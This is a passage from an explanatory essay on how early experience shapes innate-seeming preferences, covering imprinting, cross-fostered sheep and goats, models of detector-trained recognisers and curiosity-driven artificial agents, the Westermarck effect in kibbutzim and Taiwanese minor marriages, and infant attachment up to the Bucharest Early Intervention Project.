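The ducklings support Griffiths and Machery on this point. Experience can easily redirect the mallard preference, even though it is typical of the species, presumably useful, and persists without a mother or siblings. Those properties therefore do not justify inferring that a preference is hard to redirect. Ariew could reply that the preference is innate with respect to hearing a mother, but not with respect to hearing a duckling's voice. That is consistent, but "innate" then needs the same qualification as "canalized" and adds little to it. *Irretrievably confused?*, which defends Ariew against Griffiths and Machery but finds other flaws in his account, also makes innateness depend on context. It defines a trait as innate if the environment does not induce it, and argues that whether the environment induces a trait depends on which alternatives are being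 compared.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* lists another attempt to repair the concept of innateness, which counts psychological traits as innate if the environment merely triggers them. The chick's preference for heads and necks fits this well, because time in a running wheel carries no information about hens. The mallard preference fits badly, because the duckling's own call has the same rate as the mother's, and hearing it supplies part of what the duckling later recognises.

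So a canalized trait can require experience, and experience can even help buffer it. To predict when a trait will fail, we need to know which experiences it depends on and how reliably they occur.

### Lambs raised by goats

In mammals, early experience can redirect sexual preferences as well as attachments. In 1998, Keith Kendrick, a neuroscientist at the Babraham Institute in Cambridge, and his colleagues reported on lambs raised by goats and kids raised by sheep. There were 21 lambs and 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys*.

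Kendrick (2002), in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, explains that the fostered animals lived in mixed groups, so they could always see and meet their own species. Some had a foster sibling of their own species, and others had one of their foster mother's species. For comparison, the team raised other sheep and goats with their own mothers in the same mixed groups.

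Fostering changed only some behaviour. Goats play and groom themselves more than sheep do, and the fostered young became more like their foster mother's species in both respects. Their calls, climbing, browsing and aggression stayed typical of their own species.

When they were mature, the animals chose between tethered sheep and goats in daily tests. Fostered males almost always chose to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species. Fostered females shifted less, choosing the two species about equally. Animals raised by their own mothers had also lived with both species since birth but chose only their own, so familiarity alone can't explain the result. The species of the foster sibling made no clear difference. In a separate test, the fostered animals also preferred photographs of faces from their foster mother's species.

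The researchers then moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years there. Within one to two years, the females were mating only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the foster species. Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated sons and daughters differently. Males castrated within two days of birth still developed nearly the same preference, so the sex difference probably comes from hormones acting on the brain before or just after birth.

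The fostered animals therefore still sought company and mates, but they now preferred the species that had nursed them. Males sometimes mated with their own species, especially when they had no alternative, but their preference was remarkably durable for something that depended on which animal had nursed them.

A single upbringing can also give different drives different objects. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes mallard drakes raised by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings. As adults, they flocked with mallards but courted geese. In nature, a bird's siblings and parents belong to the same species, so it can learn about flockmates from its siblings and mates from its parents without conflict.

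Even a preference for one's own species may depend on how parents behave. Young male zebra finches raised by a mixed pair, one zebra finch and one Bengalese finch, grew up to court zebra finches. Carel ten Cate observed that the zebra finch parent in such families interacted with the young more. When he reduced this contact, for instance by putting the zebra finch parent behind wire mesh, the males' later preferences moved towards Bengalese finches. Bolhuis concludes that a built-in bias towards their own species isn't needed to explain the results.

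### A detector that trains a recogniser

Genes can't wire a drive directly to the neurons that represent a particular mother, just as they can't wire a mouse's escape response directly to the neurons that learn to represent birds. The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that this is true of learned concepts in general. But something must connect the neurons that represent the mother to the circuits that make the young bird want to stay close.

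Steven Byrnes proposes a solution in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), though he warns that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply. In his hypothesis, a simple detector in the steering subsystem reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother. A second circuit, the recogniser, receives richer visual information that the bird is learning to use. During the sensitive period, the detector trains the recogniser to respond to whatever is in view. Training then stops permanently, and the recogniser's output becomes a reward for being near the object and for planning to get near it.

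A standard learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose the recogniser adds up the visible features *x<sub>i</sub>*, each multiplied by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, to give a score *m*, and the detector gives a score *d* of 1 when something mother-like is present. After each look, every weight changes by

Δ*w<sub>i</sub>* = η(*d* − *m*)*x<sub>i</sub>*,

where η is the learning rate.

In an invented example, the mother has three visible features: feathers, a brown colour and a torn comb. All the weights start at 0, and η is 0.1. After one look, each weight is 0.1 and the mother scores 0.3. After two looks, each weight is 0.17 and she scores 0.51. With enough looks, the weights approach one-third and her score approaches 1. When the sensitive period ends, η drops to 0 and the weights stop changing. Another brown hen with an undamaged comb then scores two-thirds, and a black leather boot scores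 0. If the boot had moved past during the sensitive period instead of the mother, the same rule would have given the boot a score near 1 and the mother 0.

Parts of this hypothesis fit the chick experiments well, including the crude cue and the separate learner. But chicks can reverse their preferences later, so learning can't stop as completely as Byrnes suggests. The timing is also a problem, because chicks learned about a red box before the preference for heads and necks had appeared. That preference still affected their choices afterwards. These findings suggest that the head-and-neck detector steers the chick's attention and approach but doesn't train the recogniser. A cruder detector, for movement or size, could still train it.

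Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, has proposed a more general version called proxy matching. A system that learns from a poor detector may simply copy the detector's mistakes. Cannell suggests that the brain avoids this because it has already sorted its experience into natural categories, so the detector only has to indicate which category it matches best.

Suppose, again as an invented example, that a chick's brain has learned to distinguish its mother, its siblings and grass. The detector fires on 80% of glimpses of the mother, 20% of glimpses of siblings and 5% of glimpses of grass. If the brain attaches the reward to the whole category that matches best, the mother, the chick will also respond to the 20% of glimpses of her that the detector missed and will ignore the siblings that sometimes triggered it, so the learned recogniser can be more accurate than the detector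 that selected it.

Cannell hopes that the same process could explain sexual attraction and, with simple cues such as facial expressions, the ability to care about what other people feel. This is also a hypothesis, since nobody has traced such a circuit from a built-in detector to a learned category in a chick, let alone in a person. The process also depends on the mother being the category that best matches the cue. When she isn't, young animals can attach to something else, as the goslings did when they followed Lorenz instead of their mother.

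### Chicks and artificial agents in matched surroundings

Researchers can test how much must be built into a bird by giving an artificial agent the same upbringing. Justin Wood's laboratory raises chicks in white plastic chambers where the only objects are virtual ones on two screens. The eggs hatch in darkness, and the researchers wear night-vision goggles to move the chicks, so they control everything the chicks see. The chicks eat grain because a heap of grain, unlike a solid object, has no fixed shape. The team can then build a virtual copy of the chamber for the artificial agent.

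*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) includes an imprinting experiment of this kind. Each agent grew up alone with one object. The agent had a neural network for vision and learned through a curiosity reward, which favoured experiences the agent couldn't yet predict. The agents later spent more than half their time with the familiar object when the alternative differed in colour or shape. This happened only if the researchers switched learning off after rearing. Otherwise the agents kept looking for something new.

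These agents had no detector for heads, necks or mothers, so a preference for a familiar object can arise from general-purpose learning, as long as something ends the search for novelty. But each agent had only one object to learn about, whereas a chick in a farmyard sees many and may need the crude preference mainly to choose the right one.

Recognition is a harder test, because a chick needs to know its mother from the side as well as the front. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that chicks can do this after seeing a single object from a limited range of angles, whereas machine vision typically needs thousands to millions of labelled images. This gap may be partly due to unequal training, since a chick that walks around one object sees a great many images of it. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*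 (2021) found that networks trained on images from a virtual chamber could solve the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

The machines did worse when they also had to control their own movements. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) compared chicks with curiosity-driven agents raised in virtual copies of their chambers. The agents developed something like imprinting but tended to recognise the object only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks could recognise it from new ones.

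Chicks also seem to hatch with some assumptions about objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) tested whether chicks expect a hidden object to stay where it disappeared. Eight chicks grew up in a virtual world where nothing passed behind anything else, and they still searched where the object had disappeared. Another eight saw objects vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another, thousands of times and without exception, yet they searched in the same place as the first group. This expectation is much more rigid than a chick's choice of companion, which a few days with a different ball can reverse.

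The 2023 comparison also found that the chicks turned out more alike than the agents. Both groups had been raised with a single object in a nearly empty room, so richer surroundings can't explain the chicks' uniformity. It must be due at least partly to what they already had when they hatched.

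## Sexual aversion between people raised together

The lambs that goats had nursed grew up to desire goats, but in people, growing up beside a particular child seems to reduce later desire for that person. The Finnish sociologist Edward Westermarck proposed this in 1891, and later wrote of "a remarkable absence of erotic feelings between people living closely together from childhood". He thought the aversion was innate, had evolved to prevent inbreeding, and gave rise to the incest taboo. Sigmund Freud thought instead that people's first desires are incestuous and that the taboo exists to suppress them. Most anthropologists sided with Freud until the 1960s.

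### Why upbringing can stand in for kinship

Inbreeding is harmful mainly because relatives tend to carry the same recessive variants. Suppose a woman has one copy of a harmful recessive variant and her partner has none. Each of their children has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting it. If a son and daughter had a child together, that child would have a 1 in 16 chance (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4) of inheriting two copies. With an unrelated partner, the risk from a rare variant is close to zero.

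People can't see each other's genes, so they have to recognize siblings by other signs. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child couldn't learn these signs from experience, because checking a sign would require already knowing who the siblings are. A thirsty rat can learn to seek water because drinking brings relief, but a correct guess about kinship brings no such feedback. The genome therefore has to specify the sign. Among foragers, mothers kept their children near them for years, and the children someone grew up with were often siblings, so a shared childhood home could serve as a cue to kinship.

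In ordinary families, kinship and shared upbringing go together. Leedale, Vullioud and colleagues (2024), in *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis*, separated the two by moving pups to foster colonies when they were about nine days old. When the animals matured, the researchers formed 31 male–female pairs, some related and some not, some reared together and some apart. Pairs reared together almost never mated, even if they were unrelated, while pairs reared apart mated readily, even if they were siblings. Reproductive hormones rose in 14 of the 15 females paired with an unfamiliar male and stayed low in 15 of the 16 paired with a familiar one. Researchers could not do this experiment with children, but two societies did something close to it for other reasons.

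### Children of the kibbutz

Kibbutzim are rural collective communities in Israel. Until about the 1980s, most of them raised children from birth in groups of the same age. The children ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way in 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 of the couples (0.5%) had grown up in the same group.

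None of the 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, notes that eight couples had joined the same group only after age six, and 12, including those eight, only after age three. Shepher inferred a sensitive period from birth to six, but Luo points out that the same counts would also fit a period from birth to three.

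Marriage is also a poor measure of desire. Most young people from kibbutzim served in the army and met many other potential partners before they married. In 1985 John Hartung reanalysed Shepher's data and found that marriages within groups were about as common as expected by chance, given the other partners available.

For *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, Shor and Simchai (2009) instead interviewed 60 adults from 22 kibbutzim about what they had felt toward the peers they grew up with. All had lived in the communal system until at least age six. A third remembered strong attraction to at least one of these peers, and another 20% remembered moderate attraction. About 43% had felt indifferent, and only two people described aversion.

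These results count against a strong, universal aversion but are compatible with reduced attraction. Shor and Simchai counted anyone who had been attracted to even one peer, and the average group contained about six peers of the opposite sex. If a person independently had a 12% chance of attraction to each of six peers, the chance of attraction to at least one would be 1 − 0.88<sup>6</sup>, or 54%. The study did not measure attraction to outsiders, so it can't show whether 12% is low. Critics also suggested that people might exaggerate attraction to please an interviewer. Shor and Simchai replied that kibbutz society disapproved of such feelings, so people were more likely to hide them.

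That disapproval could also explain the missing marriages. Shepher maintained that parents welcomed matches within a group, but *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) found that this claim rested on one parent's joke, and that several earlier studies had described strong pressure against such relationships. Half of the 60 interviewees said they had not wanted to damage the group. Those from close-knit groups were also much less likely to report attraction to other members, though romances might have made the other groups less close-knit. The kibbutz evidence alone can't separate the effects of early closeness from those of social norms.

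### Brides adopted as children

In northern Taiwan, social pressure favoured marriage between children raised together. Many families adopted a girl, often as a baby, and raised her to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf called this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the bride and groom usually met as adults on their wedding day. Wolf reconstructed about 20,000 marriages from household registers that the Japanese colonial government had begun in 1905.

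Wolf reports in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* that women adopted early into minor marriages had 40% fewer children than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. According to relatives and neighbours of 551 women, those who had married a childhood companion were also more than twice as likely to have affairs.

Fertility also depended on when the girl arrived. The last column of the table subtracts five births for each divorce, Wolf's rough estimate of how many children the couple would have had if they had stayed married.

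| Bride's age at adoption | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 185 | 122 |
| 1 | 197 | 134 |
| 2 | 210 | 159 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 5 | 225 | 184 |
| 7 | 253 | 218 |
| 9 | 266 | 248 |

Wolf concluded that the effect is strongest when a couple meets before the younger partner is three, and that it fades by about age ten. It was also weaker when the husband was at least eight years older, perhaps because he was already at school when the baby arrived and rarely played with her.

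Low fertility has many possible causes besides lack of desire. Families often treated adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, and neighbours looked down on minor marriages. These conditions could have made any couple unhappy. But all the marriages in the table were minor marriages, so their low status can't easily explain why fertility rose with the age at adoption.

Harsh treatment could explain the rise if girls adopted earlier endured more of it. Wolf's data allow a partial test, because about 5% of the brides had joined the family before their future husband was born. If only the bride's age mattered, his main table implies that such brides adopted before age five would have had about 217 births per 1,000 years of marriage. They had 193, closer to the 180 for couples in which the bride was the baby and the boy was under five. The younger partner's age therefore seems to matter,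 whether that partner is the bride or the groom. But the comparison rests on only about 4,500 years of marriage, and the figures vary irregularly from one age to the next.

Another objection is that families did not choose these marriages at random. Wang, Kok and Chuang (2008), in *Who Married How?*, describe a complex mixture of motives behind parents' choice of marriage type. If poorer or less healthy families adopted brides earlier, that could produce some of the pattern. The brides were not a small, unusual group, since nearly half the women over 30 whom Wolf met in the late 1950s had married this way. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* reports that 3,046 women in northern Taiwan gave away most of their 6,201 daughters before age one. Such widespread adoption makes strong selection of particular girls less likely, but families that adopted at birth may still have differed from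 those that waited.

Shor also cites an argument that these couples had grown up as brother and sister and then had to break the incest taboo. A learned rule, rather than an evolved response, could then have reduced their desire. This explanation would still have to account for why the rule had less effect on a girl who arrived at five than on one who arrived as a baby.

Couples in minor marriages had more than four children on average, so "aversion" is too strong a word for many of them. But parents wanted grandsons and wives had little power to refuse sex, so the number of children is a poor guide to how willing the couples were. The Taiwanese evidence is better than the kibbutz evidence because the marriages went worse when the partners had met very young, even though social pressure supported those marriages.

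### Seeing a mother with a newborn

Lieberman and her co-authors studied real siblings, using questionnaires from more than 600 people. They proposed that people estimate kinship from two cues. The first is seeing their own mother care for a newborn, which almost guarantees that the baby is a sibling. Younger children can't have seen their mother care for an older sibling as a newborn, so the proposed cue for them is the number of years the two lived together while growing up.

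The researchers measured willingness to help by asking how many favours people had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. They measured aversion by asking how disgusting sex with the sibling would be and how wrong people thought incest was between siblings they didn't know. The table shows the correlation between each answer and years of shared residence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

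| Measure | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to help | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Without the newborn cue, people who had lived with a sibling for longer helped them more and felt more averse to incest. When the cue was present, help and aversion were high on average, and extra years together made little difference. About 14 to 18 years of living together had the same effect as the newborn cue alone. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the newborn cue dominates when both are available, and that the brain combines the two into a single estimate of kinship, which affects both kindness and desire.

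The newborn cue also predicted help when the researchers looked only at people's behaviour towards younger siblings. Without that restriction, the pattern might simply reflect differences between older and younger siblings, since only older ones can have the cue. The correlation between the cue and help was 0.32, and 0.22 after accounting for years together. The correlation for years together fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after accounting for the cue. But only 26 of those 128 sibling pairs lacked the cue. The researchers also inferred the cue if a person had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother, without asking what the person had seen.

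The newborn cue may help explain how people raised on kibbutzim judge incest. In a 2012 survey by Lieberman and Lobel, which Shor discusses, 49 people raised there judged sex between siblings much more wrong than sex between classmates, even though they had spent far more time with their classmates. Brothers and sisters of different ages slept in separate houses. Shor attributes the difference mainly to the incest taboo. But children also visited their parents every afternoon, when an older child could have seen their mother with a new baby. The survey can't show how much the taboo and the newborn cue each contributed. Its evidence on attraction was also mixed. Men who had lived with a female classmate for longer found her less attractive, while women who had lived with a male classmate for longer found him more attractive.

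### Later tests in families

Later studies of siblings have given the two-cue model mixed support. Luo surveyed Chinese students whose only sibling was of the opposite sex. Among men without the newborn cue, those less than three years apart in age from their sister averaged 9.85 on a measure of aversion to sibling incest, compared with 7.15 for those further apart. This is consistent with a sensitive period before age three, but Luo found no such difference among women or among men with the newborn cue. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, living longer with a sibling of the opposite sex did not have the expected effect either.

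Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults about their actual behaviour. About 13% reported sexual contact with a sibling. Contact was more common between half-siblings and step-siblings than between full siblings. People who had lived in closer proximity to a sibling were slightly less likely to report contact, but the link disappeared after the researchers accounted for other factors, such as abuse by a parent and family attitudes to nudity. The newborn cue made no measurable difference to reports of contact.

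These results seriously challenge the idea that the cues prevent incest by themselves, but they are weaker evidence against an effect on desire. The contact began at about age ten on average, often as a game or out of curiosity, and about half the incidents met the researchers' definition of coercion. Closer proximity also went with less sexual interest in the sibling, which went with less contact, though this indirect effect was small. Overall, the evidence favours a modest reduction in desire, which norms can strengthen, over the reliable disgust that some of Westermarck's supporters have described.

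### When the cue points to the wrong person

A shared home is a good sign of kinship only if siblings live together and other children live elsewhere. Suppose that in a forager camp, 19 of every 20 children who share a home with someone are that person's siblings. A person who loses sexual interest in housemates will then be mistaken about only one in 20. In a kibbutz house with 15 children of the same age, almost none except twins are siblings, so the same response is nearly always wrong. Sorting experience into natural categories, as in proxy matching, would not correct the error, because "children I grew up with" is the category that best fits the cue.

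The opposite error can occur when siblings grow up in different homes. Mole-rat siblings reared apart mated like strangers. The human evidence is less direct, but the two-cue model predicts the same risk for a brother and sister who first meet as adults, because they have had neither cue.

Either error can occur in someone with nothing wrong with them. Children with leptin deficiency lack a working hormone, and replacing it corrects their hunger. But a Taiwanese bride who felt no desire for her husband needn't have had any faulty gene or injury. If she had grown up in another house, the same development could have left her free to desire him. Knowing that someone isn't a genetic relative may not correct the response either. In the 2007 study, years of living together still predicted how much people helped siblings they believed to be step-siblings or adopted, and how averse they were to sex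 with them.

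## Infants' attachment to caregivers, and what institutional care does to it

Attachment, a young child's lasting bond to particular caregivers, forms long before growing up together can affect whom people desire. Children show it by seeking those caregivers when frightened or distressed. Nearly every child raised in a family forms this bond, so finding out how far it depends on a steady caregiver requires studying children who don't have one. Scientists could not deliberately raise children without caregivers, but Romania's communist government came close to doing so when it filled large institutions with infants.

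### How an infant becomes attached

A newborn can cry, grasp and root for the breast, and within about two months it starts smiling at people. These behaviours bring adults closer, and at first the baby accepts comfort from almost anyone. By about three months most babies smile and babble more readily at people they know. In the second half of the first year they begin to protest when one particular person leaves, and once they can crawl they follow that person. In 1964 Rudolph Schaffer and Peggy Emerson reported that most of the 60 infants they studied in Glasgow reached this stage at around seven to nine months. By 18 months most of the infants were attached to more than one person.

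The British psychiatrist John Bowlby disagreed with the many psychologists who once thought that babies love their mothers because mothers feed them. In *The Role of Attachment in Personality Development and Psychopathology*, he points out that if this were true, a one-year-old would readily go to anyone who offered food, which is not what happens. The American psychologist Harry Harlow found experimental support for Bowlby's view when he gave infant rhesus monkeys two dummy mothers, a hard one that provided milk and a soft one that did not. The monkeys strongly preferred the soft one.

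Bowlby proposed that attachment has its own control system, somewhat like a thermostat, which turns on the heat when a room gets colder than its setting. The child's brain keeps track of how near and available the caregiver is. Fright, tiredness or illness makes the child cry, reach out or run to the caregiver, and comfort switches this behaviour off, so the child goes back to playing.

Towards the end of the first year, the child begins to predict how the caregiver will respond. Bowlby called these predictions working models. A child who expects help can explore more boldly, using the caregiver as a secure base to return to. Around the middle of the third year, such a child becomes confident enough to spend half a day away from the caregiver.

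### What Bowlby took from Hinde and Waddington

Bowlby (1969), in *Attachment and Loss*, rejected the question of whether attachment is innate or acquired, comparing it to asking whether a rectangle's area comes from its length or its width. He instead borrowed two terms from the ethologist Robert Hinde. A trait is environmentally stable if differences in surroundings have little influence on its development, and environmentally labile if they have a lot. Eye colour and nest-building in birds are near the stable end, and body weight and piano-playing are near the labile end. An environmentally stable trait has a flat reaction norm, like plant A's height.

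Bowlby added that a species' behaviour is stable only within its usual range of surroundings. Tits can't breed where there are no nesting holes, and moths that steer by light fly into candle flames. He therefore argued that nobody can understand a behavioural system without knowing the environment in which it evolved. He called that environment the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, which is another name for the expected environment. For people, he identified it with about two million years of hunting and gathering. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, a span equal to 0.5% of that time.

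Bowlby thought the main function of attachment was protection, because a child alone in the environment where humans evolved was easy prey for leopards and other predators. He also concluded from studies of hunter-gatherers that the tie between a mother and her children was always present. Natural selection could therefore produce an attachment system that worked only if the child had a caregiver, because a child without one would rarely have survived anyway.

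Waddington's influence is clearest in Bowlby's second volume, *Separation* (1973), which has a section called "Developmental pathways and homeorhesis", after Waddington's word for a return to a path. Simply Psychology's *Canalization Hypothesis of Attachment Theory* compares a child's working models to a ball on Waddington's hillside. They are easy to redirect at first, when the ball is near the top, but become harder to change as development continues.

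In Bowlby's account, other people help keep a child's development on the same path. A child's pattern of attachment tends to persist because parents usually go on treating the child in the same way, and the child's behaviour encourages them to do so. For example, an anxious child whines and clings, which can irritate a parent and make the child more anxious. During the first two or three years, the pattern can change if the parent's behaviour changes. Later, Bowlby thought, it increasingly becomes the child's own, and the child carries it into new relationships.

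He probably overestimated how strongly attachment patterns are canalized. He relied on two small samples in which nearly all children had the same pattern at age six as at 12 months. Chris Fraley pooled a larger set of studies in 2002 and estimated a correlation of only about 0.39 between security in infancy and security at later ages. Whether a child forms a bond and what kind of bond it forms therefore need separate tests, because one could be stable and the other easily changed.

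### The Strange Situation

Researchers usually assess the quality of attachment with the Strange Situation, a laboratory procedure that the psychologist Mary Ainsworth developed in the 1960s. The procedure slightly frightens a child of about one year to activate the attachment system. It has eight episodes of about three minutes each, which *Attachment and autism spectrum conditions* describes. The child and caregiver enter an unfamiliar room with toys, and the child has time to explore. A stranger comes in and gradually approaches the child. The caregiver leaves the child with the stranger, returns, and then leaves the child alone. The stranger comes back, followed by the caregiver.

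Trained coders watch a recording and pay particular attention to the two reunions. *The First 20,000 Strange Situation Procedures* (Madigan, Fearon and colleagues, 2023) combined 285 studies of 20,720 pairs of children and parents. The shares in the table are its worldwide estimates for each pattern.

| Pattern | Typical behaviour when the caregiver returns | Share of children |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Shows distress openly, accepts comfort and goes back to exploring | 51.6% |
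| Avoidant | Avoids contact and shows little emotion | 14.7% |
| Resistant | Is very upset and wants contact, but does not settle | 10.2% |
| Disorganized | Has no clear strategy, and may freeze or mix approach with avoidance | 23.5% |

The figures were about the same for mothers and fathers, and for boys and girls. Avoidant attachment has become less common over the decades. Both avoidant and disorganized attachment were more common in families facing social or economic hardship. Disorganized attachment was also more common among children who had a parent with a mental illness, had been maltreated, or had been adopted from foster or institutional care.

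Almost half of these children were insecure, but insecure children are still attached. *The Relation Between Attachment and Depression in Children and Adolescents* links each insecure pattern to a different history of care. Avoidant children have usually experienced rejection or consistently insensitive care, and they play down their need for comfort. Resistant children have experienced inconsistent care, and they exaggerate that need to keep the caregiver's attention. Both strategies keep the child in contact with a particular person.

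Children whose social development differs markedly from the norm can still become attached to their caregivers. In *A short-term longitudinal study of correlates and sequelae of attachment security*, every autistic child tested showed clear signs of attachment to the parent, although many also showed odd or disorganized behaviour that the coders attributed to autism.

Genetic differences seem to matter little for the quality of attachment in infancy. In 2003, Caroline Bokhorst and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins and detected no genetic contribution to differences in security. This fits Bowlby's view that the quality of attachment depends mainly on care. The test of attachment is fairly noisy, though, which would hide small genetic effects. In *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment* (2026), two trained coders agreed on a child's attachment pattern 77% of the time.

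### Different cultures and many caregivers

Madigan and colleagues found that the shares of infants in the four attachment categories differed between North America and other regions, particularly Asia, the Middle East and South America. Parents in these regions may treat infants differently, or the test may measure something different there. Ainsworth developed her categories with middle-class American families, and anthropologists such as Naomi Quinn and Jeannette Mageo have argued that these categories reflect American ideas about a well-adjusted child.

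The strongest version of this criticism concerns the separations, which should be mildly stressful for every child. In the 1980s Keiko Takahashi tested 60 infants in Sapporo, Japan, where mothers rarely left babies with anyone else. She classified 32% as resistant, compared with 10% worldwide, and none as avoidant. Many became so upset when left alone that the researchers had to cut the episode short. These infants may have trusted their mothers but found the test much more frightening than an American baby would. In Bielefeld in northern Germany, by contrast, Karin and Klaus Grossmann classified about half the infants as avoidant. Parents there encouraged early independence, so infants who ignored a returning mother might partly have been behaving as they had been taught.

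This criticism weakens comparisons of attachment quality between cultures more than it weakens the claim that infants become attached. The Japanese infants were extremely upset when their mothers left, which suggests a strong bond.

Societies in which many people care for each baby provide a harder test. Such care is common outside industrial countries, although Bowlby dismissed that idea. Among the Efe, foragers in the Congo's Ituri forest, Edward Tronick and colleagues found that infants had an average of 14 caregivers in the first months of life. By 18 weeks, infants spent about 60% of their time with people other than their mothers, and these caregivers sometimes nursed them too. Even so, Efe infants generally preferred their mothers by the end of the first year. This fits Bowlby's own description of most children as having a hierarchy of people they go to, with one at the top.

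Having several caregivers is different from having none available when an infant needs one. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues compared two groups of kibbutz infants who spent their days in similar communal nurseries. They found that 80% of the infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, compared with only 48% of those who slept in the communal house, where one or two adults watched over many children at night. Both groups had formed attachments, but the sleeping arrangements seem to have affected how secure those attachments were.

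### Attachment to a caregiver who causes pain

A system that reliably attaches a child to whoever is there will also attach a child to someone harmful. Experiments with rats show how this can happen. A newborn rat is blind and deaf, and finds its mother by her smell, which it has to learn. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* describes experiments in which researchers gave pups a new odour together with a 0.5-milliamp electric shock. An adult rat would learn to avoid the odour, but the pups later approached it. The odour became about as attractive as one paired with stroking, milk or warmth, and it produced some of the same social behaviour as the mother's smell.

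This is probably because a mother rat often treads on her pups or handles them roughly as she enters and leaves the nest. A pup that learned to avoid her would starve, which is much worse than putting up with the pain. In a nest, almost any smell that accompanies strong stimulation comes from the mother, so outside experiments the pairing is a good proxy cue for her.

This learning has a sensitive period, which *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* dates to the first nine days after birth. From day 10, the outcome depends on whether the mother is present. In 2006, Stephanie Moriceau and Regina Sullivan exposed slightly older pups to an odour and shocks, some with their mother and some without. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture* reports that pups without their mother learned to avoid the odour, while those with her learned to prefer it. The amygdala, a brain region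 involved in learning fear, became active in the pups without their mother. The mother's presence lowered pups' levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. When the researchers restored the hormone, pups learned to avoid the odour even with their mother present.

Pups also approach odours they smelled while a mother dragged or threw them, according to *A comparative evaluation of the role of olfaction in attachment*. But prolonged stress or maltreatment can disrupt a pup's attachment and its interactions with its mother.

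Children become attached to abusive caregivers too. *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* lists humans among many species whose young do this, and suggests that attachment gets a helpless infant care in the short term, but that the infant may have lasting difficulty handling threats and emotions. The evidence in children is observational, and nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same as in rat pups. Human infants form attachments over months and recognise people by sight and sound as well as smell.

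Maltreatment strongly affects the quality of the bond. In a 1999 synthesis by Marinus van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 48% of maltreated children had disorganized attachment. The usual explanation is that fear activates the attachment system, which drives the child toward the caregiver even when the caregiver is the source of the fear. The child can't both approach and escape the same person, so its behaviour becomes disorganized.

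Disorganized attachment is still poor evidence that a particular child has been maltreated. Suppose that 10% of the children in a town have been maltreated, and that 48% of those children and 20% of the others have disorganized attachment. Out of 1,000 children, 48 maltreated children and 180 others would have disorganized attachment. Only about one in five of these 228 children would have been maltreated.

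Researchers also disagree about whether the insecure patterns are failures of development. In 1996 the anthropologist James Chisholm argued that they are evolved responses to risky surroundings, where an infant may have to trade future growth for immediate survival. If he is right, selection favoured the plasticity that produces these patterns, and development is not buffered towards security alone.

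Haltigan, Del Giudice and Khorsand (2021), in *Growing Points in Attachment Disorganization*, extend this argument to disorganized attachment. Severe stress often weakens canalization and makes traits more variable. They suggest that when a child's usual ways of getting comfort keep failing, a similar loosening may let the child try unusual combinations of behaviour, one of which might work. They call this adaptive decanalization and say it is speculative. The hypothesis predicts that maltreated children will commonly mix avoidance and resistance, and they do. But stress could also produce these mixtures simply by disrupting the child's behaviour, so the hypothesis also needs evidence that the mixtures sometimes help.

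### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

In all these cases the child had somebody to attach to. In Romanian institutions one caregiver looked after about 12 children, and staff worked in shifts, so a child might see many adults but know none well. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested whether moving children from institutions to families would repair the damage. It is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care, according to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*.

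The study began in 2001 with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months in six Bucharest institutions. The researchers excluded children with genetic syndromes and certain other serious conditions, then drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster families they had recruited and trained, and 68 to remain in institutional care. They also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* explains that government foster care was scarcely available when the trial began, and that the researchers did not stop any child from leaving an institution if another home became available.

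Random assignment matters because families who choose a child may choose the healthiest or most sociable one. Here the two groups were similar at the start, so later differences are probably due to foster care. Many children in the other group eventually left the institutions, but the researchers still counted them in their original group, so the measured benefit is smaller than that of family care itself.

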